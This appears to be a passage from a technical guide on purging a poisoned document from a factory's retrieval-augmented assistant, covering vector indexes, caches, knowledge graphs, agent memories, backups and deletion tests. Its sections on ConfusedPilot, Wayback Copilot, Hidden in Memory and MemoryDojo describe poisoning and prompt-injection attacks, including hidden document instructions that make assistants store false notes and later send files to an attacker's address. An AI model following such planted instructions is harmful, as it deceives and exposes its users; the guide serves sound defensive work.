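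An operator moving to another database should export entries through the normal interface, which hides deleted ones, and check the export against the tombstone list before anyone can search it.

Mass deletions are the other case in which hidden entries matter. Five marked chunks will hardly affect the search for true documents, but removing all 2,000 of the compromised supplier's files might. These files probably describe the same few machines, so deleting them is like removing a whole region. They make up only a fifth of the corpus, but their share of the chunks about those machines could be far higher. Technicians who ask about those machines would then be the most likely to miss a correct manual page, so the factory should rebuild the index after such a clean-up.

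A small corpus can avoid these graph problems by using a flat index, which compares the question with every entry and has no links to break. Weaviate recommends this for small collections. Its experimental dynamic index starts flat and switches to HNSW at 10,000 objects by default. While the index is flat, deleting the bulletin can't cut off the path to the manual page.

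## Copies in caches, summaries, graphs, memories and backups

Rebuilding the entire vector index does not remove the other data that the factory's systems have derived from the bulletin. The assistant may have cached its answer of 9 bar for the next technician who asks. The monthly digest may mention the new limit, a knowledge graph may list it as a property of the pump, and a maintenance agent may have saved it to its memory for later jobs. None of these records contains the bulletin's name or hash, so to find them the operator needs a record of origin that lists the documents used to produce each one.

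| Derived record | Record of origin it needs | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Cached answer | Document and version of every chunk in the prompt | Deletes it; the next question produces a new one |
| Monthly digest | Every document in the prompt that produced it | Has it rewritten from the remaining documents |
| Graph entry | Every chunk that states the fact | Deletes it once no remaining chunk states the fact |
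| Agent's note | Everything in the agent's prompt, including older notes | Withdraws it, then checks or rewrites it |
| Backup | Its date and the documents it contains | Checks it against the tombstone list after any restore |

Some derived records come from other derived records. If the agent reads the digest and writes a note about the pump, the note's record of origin lists the digest and not the bulletin, so the operator has to follow the chain. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, define the full set of affected records for a set Φ of deleted items:

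Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

Anc(o) contains everything that record o comes from, directly or through other records. If Φ consists of the bulletin and the partner's version, Cl(Φ) also includes the cached answer, the digest and the agent's note.

### Cached answers and search caches

Cached answers are easy to replace because the system can produce them again. If each answer is stored with the identifiers of its sources, the operator can delete the answers that used the bulletin or the partner's version. Otherwise, the operator can empty the whole cache, which only makes some answers slower for a while.

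Commercial products may also keep copies that the customer can't delete. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 with documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The researchers saved a false sales report, deleted it, and repeated the same question until the answer changed. Copilot kept giving the false figures for about 42 seconds after the deletion, with a link that no longer worked. When the researchers removed the false text but kept the file, the answer took 74 seconds to change. For genuine documents, the corresponding delays were 164 and 183 seconds. The researchers attribute the delays to Copilot's use of an index that it updated only at intervals.

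Three minutes is long enough for someone to save an answer. In the paper's scenario, an employee puts Copilot's false figures into a new document, Copilot indexes it like any other, and the attacker deletes the original. The new document has a different author, name and hash, and no record of where its figures came from. The factory could have its assistant add source identifiers to every document it generates, but this wouldn't cover text that a technician copies by hand. The delays are those of Copilot in 2024, and Microsoft may have changed its indexing since.

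A search engine can keep a deleted page for much longer. The security company Lasso found that Copilot could return content from one of Lasso's own GitHub repositories. The repository had been public by mistake for a short time and was private again, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still had a copy. In *Wayback Copilot* (2025), a report available through the AI Incident Database, Lasso's researchers listed repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, picked out those that were no longer accessible, and extracted content from 20,580 of them through Bing's cache. The report describes Copilot returning content from only two repositories, so it doesn't show that Copilot could reach all 20,580.

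Lasso reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024 (Lasso, 2025). Microsoft rated it as low severity, but had closed public access to the cache by January 2025. Copilot could still read the cached pages after this change, and on 14 January 2025 the researchers used Copilot to retrieve code from a repository that was no longer on GitHub. Lasso's account ends there, so it doesn't show how Copilot behaves now.

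If the pump bulletin had been on a public website, the factory itself couldn't have emptied Bing's cache. It could have asked Microsoft to remove the page from Bing, or stopped its own assistant from using web search to answer questions about pressure limits.

### Summaries that blend several documents

The factory's digest might say that the pump now runs at up to 9 bar and that its seals need replacing every six months. The first statement comes from the bulletin and the second from the seal guide. Deleting the digest would also remove the correct advice about the seals, so it is better to rewrite the digest without the bulletin.

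In AfterDeleteBench, Saleh and colleagues tested this remedy on agents with persistent memory. Each summary had a list of the entries it came from. After a deletion, the system discarded every summary that drew on the deleted entry and rebuilt it from the remaining entries. The model had often repeated the secret from the old summary, but it never produced the secret after the rebuild. The remedy depended on complete lists of sources, which the benchmark guaranteed and an ordinary company system may not have.

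Searching the derived records for the false text is a weaker substitute. In another of the benchmark's tests, memory no longer contained the complete secret, but it did contain the secret's three parts and the rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of cases. Similarly, a digest might record that a bulletin raised the pump's limit by 3 bar. A search for "9 bar" would miss that sentence, but a model that also reads the manual could add the 3 bar to the original limit of 6.

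### Deleting a document from a knowledge graph

GraphRAG systems use a language model to extract entities and facts from documents into a knowledge graph. The graph helps an assistant answer questions whose evidence is spread over several documents. The model might extract the fact "pump, maximum pressure, 9 bar" from the bulletin.

*Lightfoot*, published in November 2026 by Uday Allu of the company Yellow.ai, sets a strict condition for deletion. G(D) is the graph that the system builds from a set of documents D. If D consists of two separate parts, A and B, then:

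delete(G(A ∪ B), B) = G(A)

After deleting B, the graph must be the same as if the system had only ever indexed A.

Lightfoot meets this condition by keeping each passage's contribution separate. One model call per passage extracts its entities and facts, and the system stores them with the passage's number. No later step in building the graph uses a language model. The system treats two names of the same type as one entity if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is at least 0.92, and adds a synonym link between entities whose names reach 0.80. Each fact keeps a list of the passages that state it, as in this example:

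| Fact about the pump | Passages that state it | After deleting the bulletin | After also deleting the partner's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum is 9 bar | Bulletin, chunks 2 and 3; partner's version | Partner's version | None, so the fact disappears |
| Maximum is 6 bar | Manual page | Manual page | Manual page |

Other systems often break the condition by merging descriptions. LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG have a model combine what several passages say about an entity into a single text, such as "a pump rated for 6 bar, later raised to 9 bar". The system can't remove only what came from the bulletin. The wording can also depend on the order in which the passages arrived.

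Model judgements cause a similar problem. Suppose a system uses a model to decide whether "feed pump" and "P-12" are the same machine, and the model links the two names with the bulletin as input. Deleting the bulletin does not remove that link. Lightfoot originally used a model for such decisions too. Removing this step saved 5,626 model calls on the full corpus and, in a test on part of the corpus, changed the share of relevant passages found by less than one percentage point.

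Capped neighbour lists are easier to overlook because they involve no model. HippoRAG 2, another GraphRAG system, links each entity to at most 100 others with similar names. If the cap were two, pump P-12 might be linked to its closest matches, P-13 and P-14, but not to P-15. If the operator then deletes every document about P-13, P-12 keeps only its link to P-14, whereas a graph rebuilt from the remaining documents would also link it to P-15.

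Allu checked the condition with a fingerprint audit. After a deletion, one process computes a fingerprint of the remaining graph. A separate process builds a new graph from the surviving documents and computes its fingerprint the same way. The new graph reuses the model's saved output for each passage, so that running the model again can't introduce differences. An earlier version of Lightfoot failed this audit because it capped its neighbour lists and compared new names with existing entities. Its graph differed from the rebuilt one by 12 entities and 340 synonym links.

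For the main test, Allu deleted 10% of the 11,402 passages in a collection of questions that require combining several facts.

| System | Time | Model calls | Same as a new graph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightfoot | 14 seconds | 0 | Yes |
| HippoRAG 2 | 9 seconds | 0 | Yes, apart from rounding |
| LightRAG | 3.7 hours | 2,187 | Not tested |
| fast-graphrag | Has no delete function | – | – |

LightRAG took so long because it rewrote the description of every entity that the deleted documents mentioned. After the deletion, the three systems that supported it retrieved none of the deleted passages that the test questions had relied on. But that check covered only whole passages, so it wouldn't have detected a false statement left in a merged description.

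HippoRAG 2 passed the audit because no entity in this corpus had more than 55 similar names, so the cap never applied. To test the cap, Allu created 160 passages, each naming one customer account and one order, and deleted every fourth. HippoRAG 2's graph then had 7,558 synonym links, 565 fewer than a newly built graph. The missing links belonged to surviving names, so this failure doesn't bring a deleted item back, but it could make true documents harder to find. A factory's parts catalogue also contains many near-identical names, though *Lightfoot* didn't measure how often the cap matters in real catalogues.

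On the same 160 passages, Lightfoot made a different error, merging 201 of the 240 names into 73 entities, one of which combined 27 customer accounts. Its deletions were exact, but the graph was wrong from the start. In a factory, this error could give one pump another pump's pressure limit even if no document was poisoned. Allu added a rule against linking names that contain different numbers, which fixed the problem and barely changed the search results.

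Allu also reviewed the code of 17 open-source GraphRAG frameworks. Only five can delete a single document along with the data derived from it, and none of the five has documentation or tests that cover whether the result matches a graph built from scratch without that document. Microsoft's GraphRAG has no document deletion, so its users have to rebuild the graph.

When Lightfoot deletes a document, it also deletes the document's cached extractions (unless another passage has the same text), the topic summaries that covered it, and the log entries that cite its passages. This suits a privacy request, but an operator removing a poisoned item should first copy the log entries into quarantine, because they show which answers may have used the false text.

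### Notes that an agent writes for itself

Agents with long-term memory save notes in one session and retrieve them in later ones. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the places where traces of a deleted memory can remain, including conversation logs, summaries, vector indexes, shared stores and audit records. A user may have to clear several of them one at a time. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), ChatGPT users have to delete saved memories, chats, files and data in connected apps separately.

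A poisoned document can put a false note into such a memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) gave assistants documents with hidden instructions to save an invented fact about the user, such as that the user wants all exported files sent to a certain address. GPT-5.5 saved the false note in up to 99.8% of cases, and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 notes meant to trigger later actions.

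The researchers then started new conversations without the document. When the assistant retrieved the false note, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. They didn't test deletion directly, but deleting a document from the corpus leaves an agent in the same position, because the note remains. The rates could differ for a fact about a machine.

False notes can also multiply. An agent that retrieves the false pump limit, sets the pump to 9 bar and records the job has created a second note. That note describes real work, so a reviewer might take it as confirmation. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added one poisoned text to a series of tasks and followed it through five memory systems. They compared the memory before and after the session containing that text to identify the original false entries, then tracked whether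 later sessions retrieved those entries or new ones. All five systems were vulnerable, but to very different degrees.

Deleting the source usually leaves most of these notes in use. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems by deleting, correcting or replacing source records. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the records derived from those sources stayed in use. The paper's own method first withdraws all the affected records, then rebuilds some and returns to use only those that pass a check. Without the initial withdrawal, an agent could copy the false limit from an old note into a new one during the repair.

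This method's design guarantees that no affected record stays in use, provided the records of origin are complete. The method also weighs the value of each repair against the work it takes. This took 57% to 76% as much work as attempting every possible repair, and in one of the two benchmarks it restored 91% to 94% as many records.

However, the method did not restore most of the withdrawn records. After a deletion, it restored 22% of the records it considered repairable in one benchmark and 5% in the other. When a corrected source replaced the false one, it restored 45% and 33%. The factory should therefore add the corrected bulletin before rebuilding the digest and the notes, so that the systems can use it as a source.

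### What to record as a note's origin

It is hard to know which parts of a prompt influenced a note. Ameur and colleagues compared two rules for identifying them. The strict rule lists everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the note, and the selective rule lists only the three items whose embeddings are closest to the note's. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) similarly proposes tracking which earlier messages each message in a conversation depends on, so that deleting a message can also remove those derived from it.

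To test the rules, Ameur and colleagues planted 71 invented secrets in long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memory. The model copied 60 of the secrets word for word into its notes, so deleting the original messages did not remove them. Under the selective rule, notes about 13 of the deleted secrets remained readable, though at least some of these gave only the topic, such as a door code, and not the secret itself. Under the strict rule, no notes about the deleted secrets remained readable.

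The strict rule also removes many harmless notes. If a note's prompt drew on f messages and the operator deletes a random share p of all messages, the note survives with this probability:

(1 − p)^f

When the operator deletes 1% of the messages, a note based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, compared with 16% for a note based on 180. In the tests, notes written from whole sessions and earlier summaries drew on 181.5 messages on average, and 73% of these notes disappeared. When the model wrote notes from four messages at a time, 3.8% disappeared. The four-message notes also led to better answers, even before any deletion.

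The system can often recover what it lost by writing new notes from the surviving messages. After the 73% loss, a score for answer quality fell from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the notes for 169 sessions took 19 minutes and raised it to 27.9.

The factory doesn't have to delete as many notes as it would if it were protecting a secret, since a note about seal replacement can be safe even if the bulletin was in the same prompt. The operator can quarantine the notes identified by the strict rule, and a reviewer can then restore those that don't repeat or rely on the false limit. This takes longer than automatic deletion but loses fewer good notes.

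Some memory software also keeps deleted text by design. Ameur and colleagues deleted memories containing secrets from mem0, a widely studied open-source memory layer. None of the remaining memories mentioned the secrets, but mem0's history file still contained the deleted text. For the pump, this matters only if someone restores notes from that file.

### Targeted removal, rebuilds and clean snapshots

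Backups contain the documents and all these derived records. Ameur and colleagues propose LinEra, a system that can make copies unreadable even when nobody can edit them. It encrypts each record with a key computed partly from the keys of the records it came from. Destroying the bulletin's key therefore makes the digest and the agent's notes unreadable too, even in old backups. The partner's version would remain readable because it has a separate origin. Before destroying the key, the factory would have to save its quarantined copy of the bulletin outside LinEra.

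The practical options for a factory that only needs correct answers are usually to remove the affected records, rebuild everything from the sources, or restore a snapshot from before the bulletin arrived.

| | Targeted removal | Rebuild from the sources | Clean snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Complete records of origin | Clean sources and the tombstone list | The date when the first false copy arrived |
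| What drives the cost | Number of affected records | Size of the corpus | Amount of material added since |
| Good data at risk | Records wrongly listed as affected | Notes that no source can reproduce | Everything since the snapshot that no source still holds |
| False data that may remain | Copies with no record of origin | Copies still in a source | Copies older than the snapshot |

*Lightfoot* estimates that LightRAG needed $9.50 of model calls to build the graph of 11,402 passages, compared with $4.89 for fast-graphrag, $2.23 for HippoRAG 2 and $1.64 for Lightfoot. At the same rates, a million passages would cost about $830 with LightRAG and $140 with Lightfoot. LightRAG made 28,529 calls to build the graph, so even its slow deletion took only about 8% as many. Lightfoot can rebuild its graph without new model calls if its saved extractions are still available.

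Restoring a snapshot can take minutes, as in Sun and colleagues' test, but replacing the data added after the snapshot takes longer. If the bulletin arrived three weeks ago and the factory receives 2,000 documents a month, about 1,400 have arrived since. The loader can add these again, checking each against the tombstone list, if the sources still have them. The agent's notes from those three weeks came from conversations, so the factory can reproduce them only if it kept the logs.

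To choose a clean snapshot, the operator also needs to know when the false claim first arrived. If someone had saved a copy of the bulletin in a project folder a month before it reached the main folder, a three-week-old snapshot would still contain it. Restoring an earlier snapshot would be safer but would lose more good data.

Targeted removal is the obvious choice for a single bulletin with good records of origin. If those records are missing, the operator can use dates instead. A digest or note written before the first false copy arrived can't contain its claim, so only later ones need to be checked or rewritten. Restoring a snapshot makes more sense if an intruder had direct access to the index or the agent's memory, since the intruder could have changed the records of origin too.

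The factory can also use different methods for different stores. It could empty the answer cache, rebuild the graph from the sources, and review the agent's notes one by one, since the notes are the hardest to replace. During the cleanup, the agent should not write new notes about the pump, because it may copy the false limit from a record that nobody has checked yet.

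## Testing that the item is gone and stays gone

By this stage the operator has deleted rows, emptied a cache and had the digest rewritten. Each delete command returned a success reply, but that confirms only that a service accepted the command. The operator has to test the running system to find out whether technicians can still get 9 bar as an answer. A removal that passes these tests is a verified removal, but a later sync or restore can undo it, so the operator also has to repeat the tests.

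### What a success reply leaves open

In several threads on OpenAI's developer forum, users report deletions that appeared to succeed but did not. These reports are not controlled tests. In *Vector Store file delete is not removing the file from vector store*, a customer deleted a file from a vector store (OpenAI's name for a searchable document store) and received the reply "deleted: true", but the file stayed in the store's list. Further attempts gave the same result. Others reported the same fault, some for several days, although one person could not reproduce it.

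OpenAI's staff later said that engineers had deployed a fix, and the customer agreed that deletion now seemed to work. The same customer then sent a delete command to a store that didn't contain the file and again received a success reply. Another customer had six or seven stores whose files no longer appeared in any list. OpenAI referred such cases to its support team.

A file can appear in a list without appearing in search results. In *Deleting vector store files does not delete them*, entries were still listed a day after the reply "deleted: true". Their status was "failed", so they may have had no searchable text. Another user in the thread got rid of such entries only by also deleting the underlying files from the account.

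Reports that the search itself returns files customers have already removed from the store are more worrying. In a 2025 thread, *File_search returns results from deleted files*, one user called this a known fault and complained that OpenAI had not responded. Another suspected that the files were stuck with the status "in_progress". In *The Assistant API responds by including the non-existent file in the annotation*, a user tested a similar fault by detaching the vector store. The assistant stopped citing deleted files, then started again when the user reattached the store, which suggests that the leftovers were in the store.

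Customers of companies other than OpenAI also report this. Behr (2025), in *Azure Search bulk document deletion via REST API not deleting everything requested*, describes deleting about 308 documents in one batch. The service returned a success code for every document, but about 130 were still in the index half an hour later. A second batch removed all but one of those. A Microsoft moderator suggested heavy load and conflicting updates as possible causes and advised checking the index in a loop.

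A test run in the first few seconds after a deletion can fail even though the deletion is working as designed. A customer of the vector database Pinecone, shobrookj, found that deleted vectors stayed visible for several seconds after the database replied to the delete request. Pinecone is "eventually consistent", which means that a change takes a moment to reach every search.

A test can also pass too early. dhanshew72 reports in *Issue (Cache Invalidation?) with Bulk Deletion of Objects using Filters* that records deleted from Weaviate were missing when looked up, but some returned in later searches. Waiting 90 seconds, upgrading the database and changing its consistency settings didn't help. The lookup was correct when the user ran it, but the user's own code sometimes uploaded deleted objects again.

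### A test sequence

The following sequence starts with the cheapest tests. It assumes that the operator has already resolved the removal request into a list of identifiers.

| Step | Test for the pump bulletin | Passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiers | Look up every document and row on the removal list, in every index | None of them is there |
| 2. Earlier questions | Repeat the searches that found the bulletin, and read the top 50 results | No result contains a removed text |
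| 3. Near-copies | Search with the quarantined texts, using hashes, MinHash and embeddings | A reviewer finds no other version of the claim |
| 4. Derived records | Check the cache, digest, graph and agent's notes | None repeats or relies on the claim |
| 5. Answers | Ask the assistant about the pump's pressure limit in many ways | It answers 6 bar |
| 6. Later states | Repeat steps 1 to 5 after the next full sync and after a restore | Every test still passes |

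The step that fails helps locate the problem. If a listed row is still there, the deletion failed. If all the listed rows are gone but a search still finds the claim, the corpus contains a copy under another identifier. If no search or derived record contains the claim but the assistant still answers 9 bar, the source may be the model itself or a store that nobody listed.

Step 2 covers more results than the assistant uses, because a false text that ranks just too low to be included in the prompt, like the partner's version, moves up when the operator deletes the chunks above it.

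The operator should run the first five steps once before deleting anything, and note which tests find the bulletin. A question that never retrieved the bulletin will pass even if the deletion failed. If the rows are already gone, the operator can use the log of past prompts to find questions that used to retrieve them.

A faulty scoring program can also produce a clean result. In one experiment, Saleh and colleagues asked models to put the answer in one field of a structured reply, but the scoring program read a different field. The program recorded no recovered secrets for two models, yet the secret appeared in 77 of 104 raw replies from one and 78 of 104 from the other. A program that checks for "9 bar" could miss the poisoned limit in a reply that gives it as 900 kPa. The factory should keep the raw replies and have someone read a sample of them.

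Testing can put the claim back. Saleh and colleagues let agents save a secret they had just reconstructed, then asked for it in a new session. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced it in all 76 cases, compared with 64 of 76 when it had not saved the secret. The effect was weaker or absent in the other two models. During step 5, the operator should therefore stop the assistant from writing to its memory and make it bypass the answer cache. Otherwise, repeating the question may return the first answer each time.

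The timing of step 6 depends on the product. According to Google's *Handle revisions after manual deletes*, Google Cloud Search keeps a deleted item's version number for 7 to 10 days and restores the item if a newer version arrives in that time. After that, the service permanently removes the item and its old version number no longer applies, so an old copy would presumably count as a new item. It therefore makes sense to test again after the tenth day, once a sync has had a chance to add the old copy.

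The factory can test a restore before an accident makes one necessary. It can restore a backup to a separate server, run the usual check against the tombstone list, and then run the test sequence there. It can also rehearse the whole procedure with harmless documents about invented pumps. Because the pumps are invented, the model can't get the answers from its training or from any other document.

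### What a run of clean tests can establish

Suppose that a share p of the technicians' questions about the pump would still produce the answer 9 bar. If the operator picks n of these questions independently, the chance that none of them reveals the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

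The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation works well with more than about 30 probes (test questions).

| Clean probes | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. But if technicians ask about the pump 50 times a month, 300 clean probes don't rule out one wrong answer every two months.

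Tavakoli and Sanderson warn that a leak in 0.5% to 1% of answers can be catastrophic in a large system. A short list of probes may miss a leak that rare. With a failure rate of 1%, 50 independent probes would all come back clean about 60% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the probes are independent, which is hard to achieve when one person writes them all. Three hundred rewordings of "What is the pump's maximum pressure?" have similar embeddings and mostly retrieve the same chunks. If they fall into 30 groups of ten, and the probes in each group always give the same result, they provide only as much evidence as 30 independent probes, and the bound is 10% instead of 1%.

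Results from agents' memories suggest that questioning the same store repeatedly adds little. Saleh and colleagues allowed up to ten questions per attempt, but 3,081 of 3,088 successful recoveries came on the first question. Most attempts that failed on the first question kept failing.

The bound also applies only to the kind of questions in the sample. A technician who asks whether it is safe to open a valve further may retrieve a chunk that they would not retrieve by asking directly about the limit. A random sample from the log of real questions, with at most one from each conversation, is therefore better than a list the operator makes up. Deliberately difficult questions are also useful, but the operator should count them separately because they don't represent normal use.

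The operator also needs to count probes separately for each state of the system. If the operator runs 150 probes before a sync and 150 after it, the bound for the current system is 2%, based only on the later 150, because the earlier probes tested a different corpus.

### Does a change in the results reveal a leftover?

In Ghost Echoes, Mukkuzhi and colleagues confirmed that deletion by identifier worked in all 270 trials. They also looked for influence that ordinary tests would miss, and interpreted the shift in the average of the top five embeddings after a deletion as residual influence from the deleted record.

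But the average has to shift even if the deletion is perfect. Suppose a record with embedding x leaves the top k, a record with embedding y takes the free place, and the other results stay the same. The average then moves by:

shift = ‖x − y‖ / k

The paper's worked example fits this formula. In it, [0.5, 0.6] replaces [0.9, 0.2] as one of three results. The distance between them is 0.566, and a third of that is about 0.19, which matches the shift given in the paper. Mukkuzhi and colleagues attribute the shift to distorted paths in the graph, but replacing one result accounts for all of it.

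The same explanation fits the main result. With five results, the median shift of 0.152 corresponds to a distance of 0.76 between the deleted record and its replacement. Because this study used embeddings of length 1, that distance equals a cosine similarity of about 0.71, which is plausible for two short, invented patient records on similar subjects. The formula also predicts a smaller shift for larger k, and the difference from the control did narrow as k increased.

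The shift in the control is harder to explain. With perfect deletion and exact search, deleting a record outside the top five should change nothing, yet the median shift was 0.041. The deletions may have disturbed the approximate search, but the paper treats the shift as background movement.

The shift after a full rebuild was identical, with the same confidence interval. Mukkuzhi and colleagues concluded that rebuilding can't restore the index that would have existed without the record, but the match suggests that the original deletion had already produced the same results as a clean index. Comparing the two result lists directly would settle this, since different lists can have the same average shift.

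Two other results have the same problem. The researchers' proposed graph repair reduced the median shift to 0.0012. If the deleted record left the top five, its replacement would have to be nearly identical to produce a shift that small, so this figure may use a different baseline. In another experiment, the researchers added 2,500 records close to a deleted one and found that searches no longer returned the neighbourhood's original results. New records that match the query better would displace the old ones in an undamaged index too.

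Ghost Echoes is therefore good evidence that deletion by identifier works, and weak evidence that a deleted record continues to influence a vector index.

A better test for leftovers compares the system with one that never contained the item. The fingerprint audit of knowledge graphs does this, and Saleh and colleagues do it with agents that never received the secret. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed the stored entries for one exchange from the conversation memory of the Gemma 3 model, then compared that memory with one built by rerunning the conversation without the exchange. An attack evaluated separately for each record could still distinguish the two.

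That difference may have arisen because the model had processed later parts of the conversation with the deleted exchange still in its context. The embedding of a manual page doesn't depend on the bulletin in this way, but a note that an agent wrote after reading the bulletin might. The factory should therefore look for lasting influence mainly in its derived records.

### An audit with paired states and control questions

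Tavakoli and Sanderson designed an audit that measures side effects as well as leaks. It runs the same questions, with the same prompts and model settings, on a RAG system in three states: before removal, after deleting the records and rebuilding the index, and with the original index but a filter that hides the records from search results. The audit scores retrieval and answers separately, because a system's answers can still include a document's contents after the system stops retrieving it.

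The audit also needs control questions, whose answers should remain available. Without them, an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score for leaks. Tavakoli and Sanderson exclude any page due for removal from the controls, so that the audit doesn't count an intended deletion as damage.

They demonstrated the audit on Wikipedia pages with a keyword search and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 questions about removed facts and 8,268 control questions. The retrieval score in the last row is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct page, scaled so that 100 means the correct page always ranked first.

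| Measure | Before removal | After deletion | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that state the removed fact | 17.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Questions the system declines to answer | 12.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% |
| Answers with a citation | 64.0% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Retrieval score on control questions | 52.3 | 52.7 | 40.4 |

More frequent refusals explain only a small part of the improvement. Among the questions the system answered, the leak rate fell from about 19% to 0.7%. The difference in leak rate between deletion and filtering may be due to chance, since their confidence intervals overlap.

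But the test was not very sensitive, because the system gave the false answer to only about 170 of the 1,000 questions before the removal. The other 830 or so could not show whether deletion had helped. An operator should calculate the 3/n bound only from questions that produced the false answer before the removal.

Tavakoli and Sanderson attribute the loss of retrieval quality with the filter to weaker results moving into the freed places, but it probably comes from some other feature of their setup. Hiding documents in a ranked list can only move the remaining ones up, and the correct pages for the control questions all remained. They describe all these numbers as illustrative and don't expect them to carry over unchanged to other systems.

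A factory that adapts the audit needs to change the scoring. After the deletion, 73% of answers neither stated the removed fact nor declined the question, and a leak score doesn't show which of those were accurate. A leak score may be enough when the purpose is secrecy, but the pump test needs separate counts of answers that give 9 bar, 6 bar or another figure, and of refusals. The control questions should cover the same pump's seals and other pumps' limits, because a careless removal is most likely to damage those answers.

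The answers have to be read as well, because a test that looked only for the bulletin's name in citations would miss two kinds of failure. In Tavakoli and Sanderson's example, the system retrieves only permitted pages and cites nothing, but still states a person's birthplace after it was removed. An answer can also cite a permitted page that doesn't support it.

### When the model or another document supplies the claim

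A language model can answer from the documents in its prompt or from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Deleting the bulletin from the corpus doesn't change the weights. If the assistant still answers 9 bar, the operator has to find out whether the answer came from the weights or from a document in the prompt, because the two problems have different fixes.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, turn retrieval off to test whether a deleted fact survives in the model's weights or in the remaining database entries. They ask each question with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval disabled. After deletion, a right answer without retrieval counts as a leak from the weights, while one that appears only with retrieval must depend on the remaining entries.

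For the pump, where the answer of interest is the false one, the results have the following meanings:

| With retrieval | Without retrieval | Likely source of 9 bar |
|---|---|---|
| 9 bar | Something else | A remaining document or derived record |
| 9 bar | 9 bar | The weights, and possibly a document too |
| 6 bar | 9 bar | The weights, but the documents currently override them |
| 6 bar | Something else | Neither, on this question |

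For the test without retrieval, the operator has to drop any instruction to answer only from the documents. Otherwise the assistant may decline to answer even if the model has learned the false figure.

Across 12,228 deletions, Raeesi and Roed found that the model gave the deleted answer without retrieval in only 0.11% of cases. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary language models, because the study tested a small model, with 382 million parameters, whose developers had trained it to look facts up instead of memorising them.

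The remaining entries were a larger problem. With its original database of 54.6 million facts, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of cases. With small databases that the researchers had filled with related entries, the rate reached 13.6%. The model had answered only about a third of those questions correctly before the deletion, so it still gave roughly two-fifths of its earlier correct answers.

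In one example, the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States. The model then found an entry listing Washington, D.C. as the seat of government and still answered correctly. In another database, the closest remaining entry was for the country's largest city, and the model answered New York City. The software was set to use the closest entry even when it was a poor match, which probably contributed to both results. If the factory's assistant has no correct page for a pump, it may give the limit for a different pump.

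The risk that the model's weights contain the false limit depends on how the factory uses the model. If it runs a general-purpose model over private documents, the model probably wasn't trained on the bulletin. A public hoax such as bixonimania is more likely to be in the training data. If the factory has trained the model further on its own documents or past answers, the false limit could be in both the weights and the corpus, and deleting more documents won't correct the weights. The factory could return to an earlier version of the model, retrain it without the bulletin, or have the assistant decline to give a pressure limit that no current document supports.

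Even if a model doesn't repeat the claim when tested without retrieval, the claim may still be in its weights. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model a series of facts and measured the probability it assigned to a statement of each. Among facts taught by repeating the same statements, those the model no longer gave in answer to any test question kept about 69% of their original rise in log-probability. The model had not lost the information, but questions about an old fact often produced the newest one instead.

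More sensitive tests of weights exist, but they need checking too. A common one measures how well a detector distinguishes removed records from records the model never saw, and treats a result near chance as successful forgetting. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) warns that deletion can fail even when the result is near chance, and succeed even when it is far from chance. Its audit first checks the detector on models retrained without the records, and measures how much results vary between independent training runs and after routine updates. This takes a lot of compute, but the evaluator does it when validating the audit, not for every deletion.

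### What a signed deletion record can attest

A supplier or auditor may ask the factory for proof of the removal. The factory can sign a record with a private key. Others can then verify that the record came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since. But a valid signature doesn't show that the record is true. If the operator signs a mistaken "deleted: true" reply, the signature will still be valid even though the item wasn't deleted.

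| Statement about the pump bulletin | What the signed record can support |
|---|---|
| The operator ordered the deletion of these rows on this date | That the signer stated this, and the exact list of rows |
| The tests found no copy in this version of the index | The questions, settings and results that the signer reported |
| No other copy exists | Nothing beyond the stores and identifiers that the tests covered |
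| The model doesn't know the claim | Only the results of the recorded tests without retrieval |
| The bulletin will not return | Nothing about later syncs, restores or uploads |

The same limits apply to more technical proofs. A proof that someone destroyed an encryption key doesn't cover copies made before the encryption, and a TSD-AUDIT record covers only the sampled searches.

*What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (Ramesh, 2026) shows that even a mathematically exact guarantee can lapse when new data arrives. Ramesh studied a memory that gives each stored entry a weight. The certificate is a proof that removing an entry with zero weight, which contributes nothing to the output, leaves the current output unchanged.

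In Ramesh's example, the memory has three entries, one with a weight of zero. After a distant fourth entry is added, recalculating over all four gives the zero-weight entry a weight of 0.033, so a memory that had already discarded that entry no longer matches one that kept the full history. The certificate was correct for the earlier state but doesn't cover the new one. A vector index works differently, but a signed removal record has the same limit. If a record is signed on Monday and Tuesday's sync brings the bulletin back, the signature is still valid.

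Ramesh also found that the software needed a check before each change took effect. In a first audit, it completed only 66 of 80 sequences of additions and deletions. A later version checked each result, recalculated it if necessary, and kept the previous valid state if the recalculation also failed. This version completed all 5,120 scheduled operations. By the same reasoning, the factory should sign its removal record after the tests rather than when the delete command returns.

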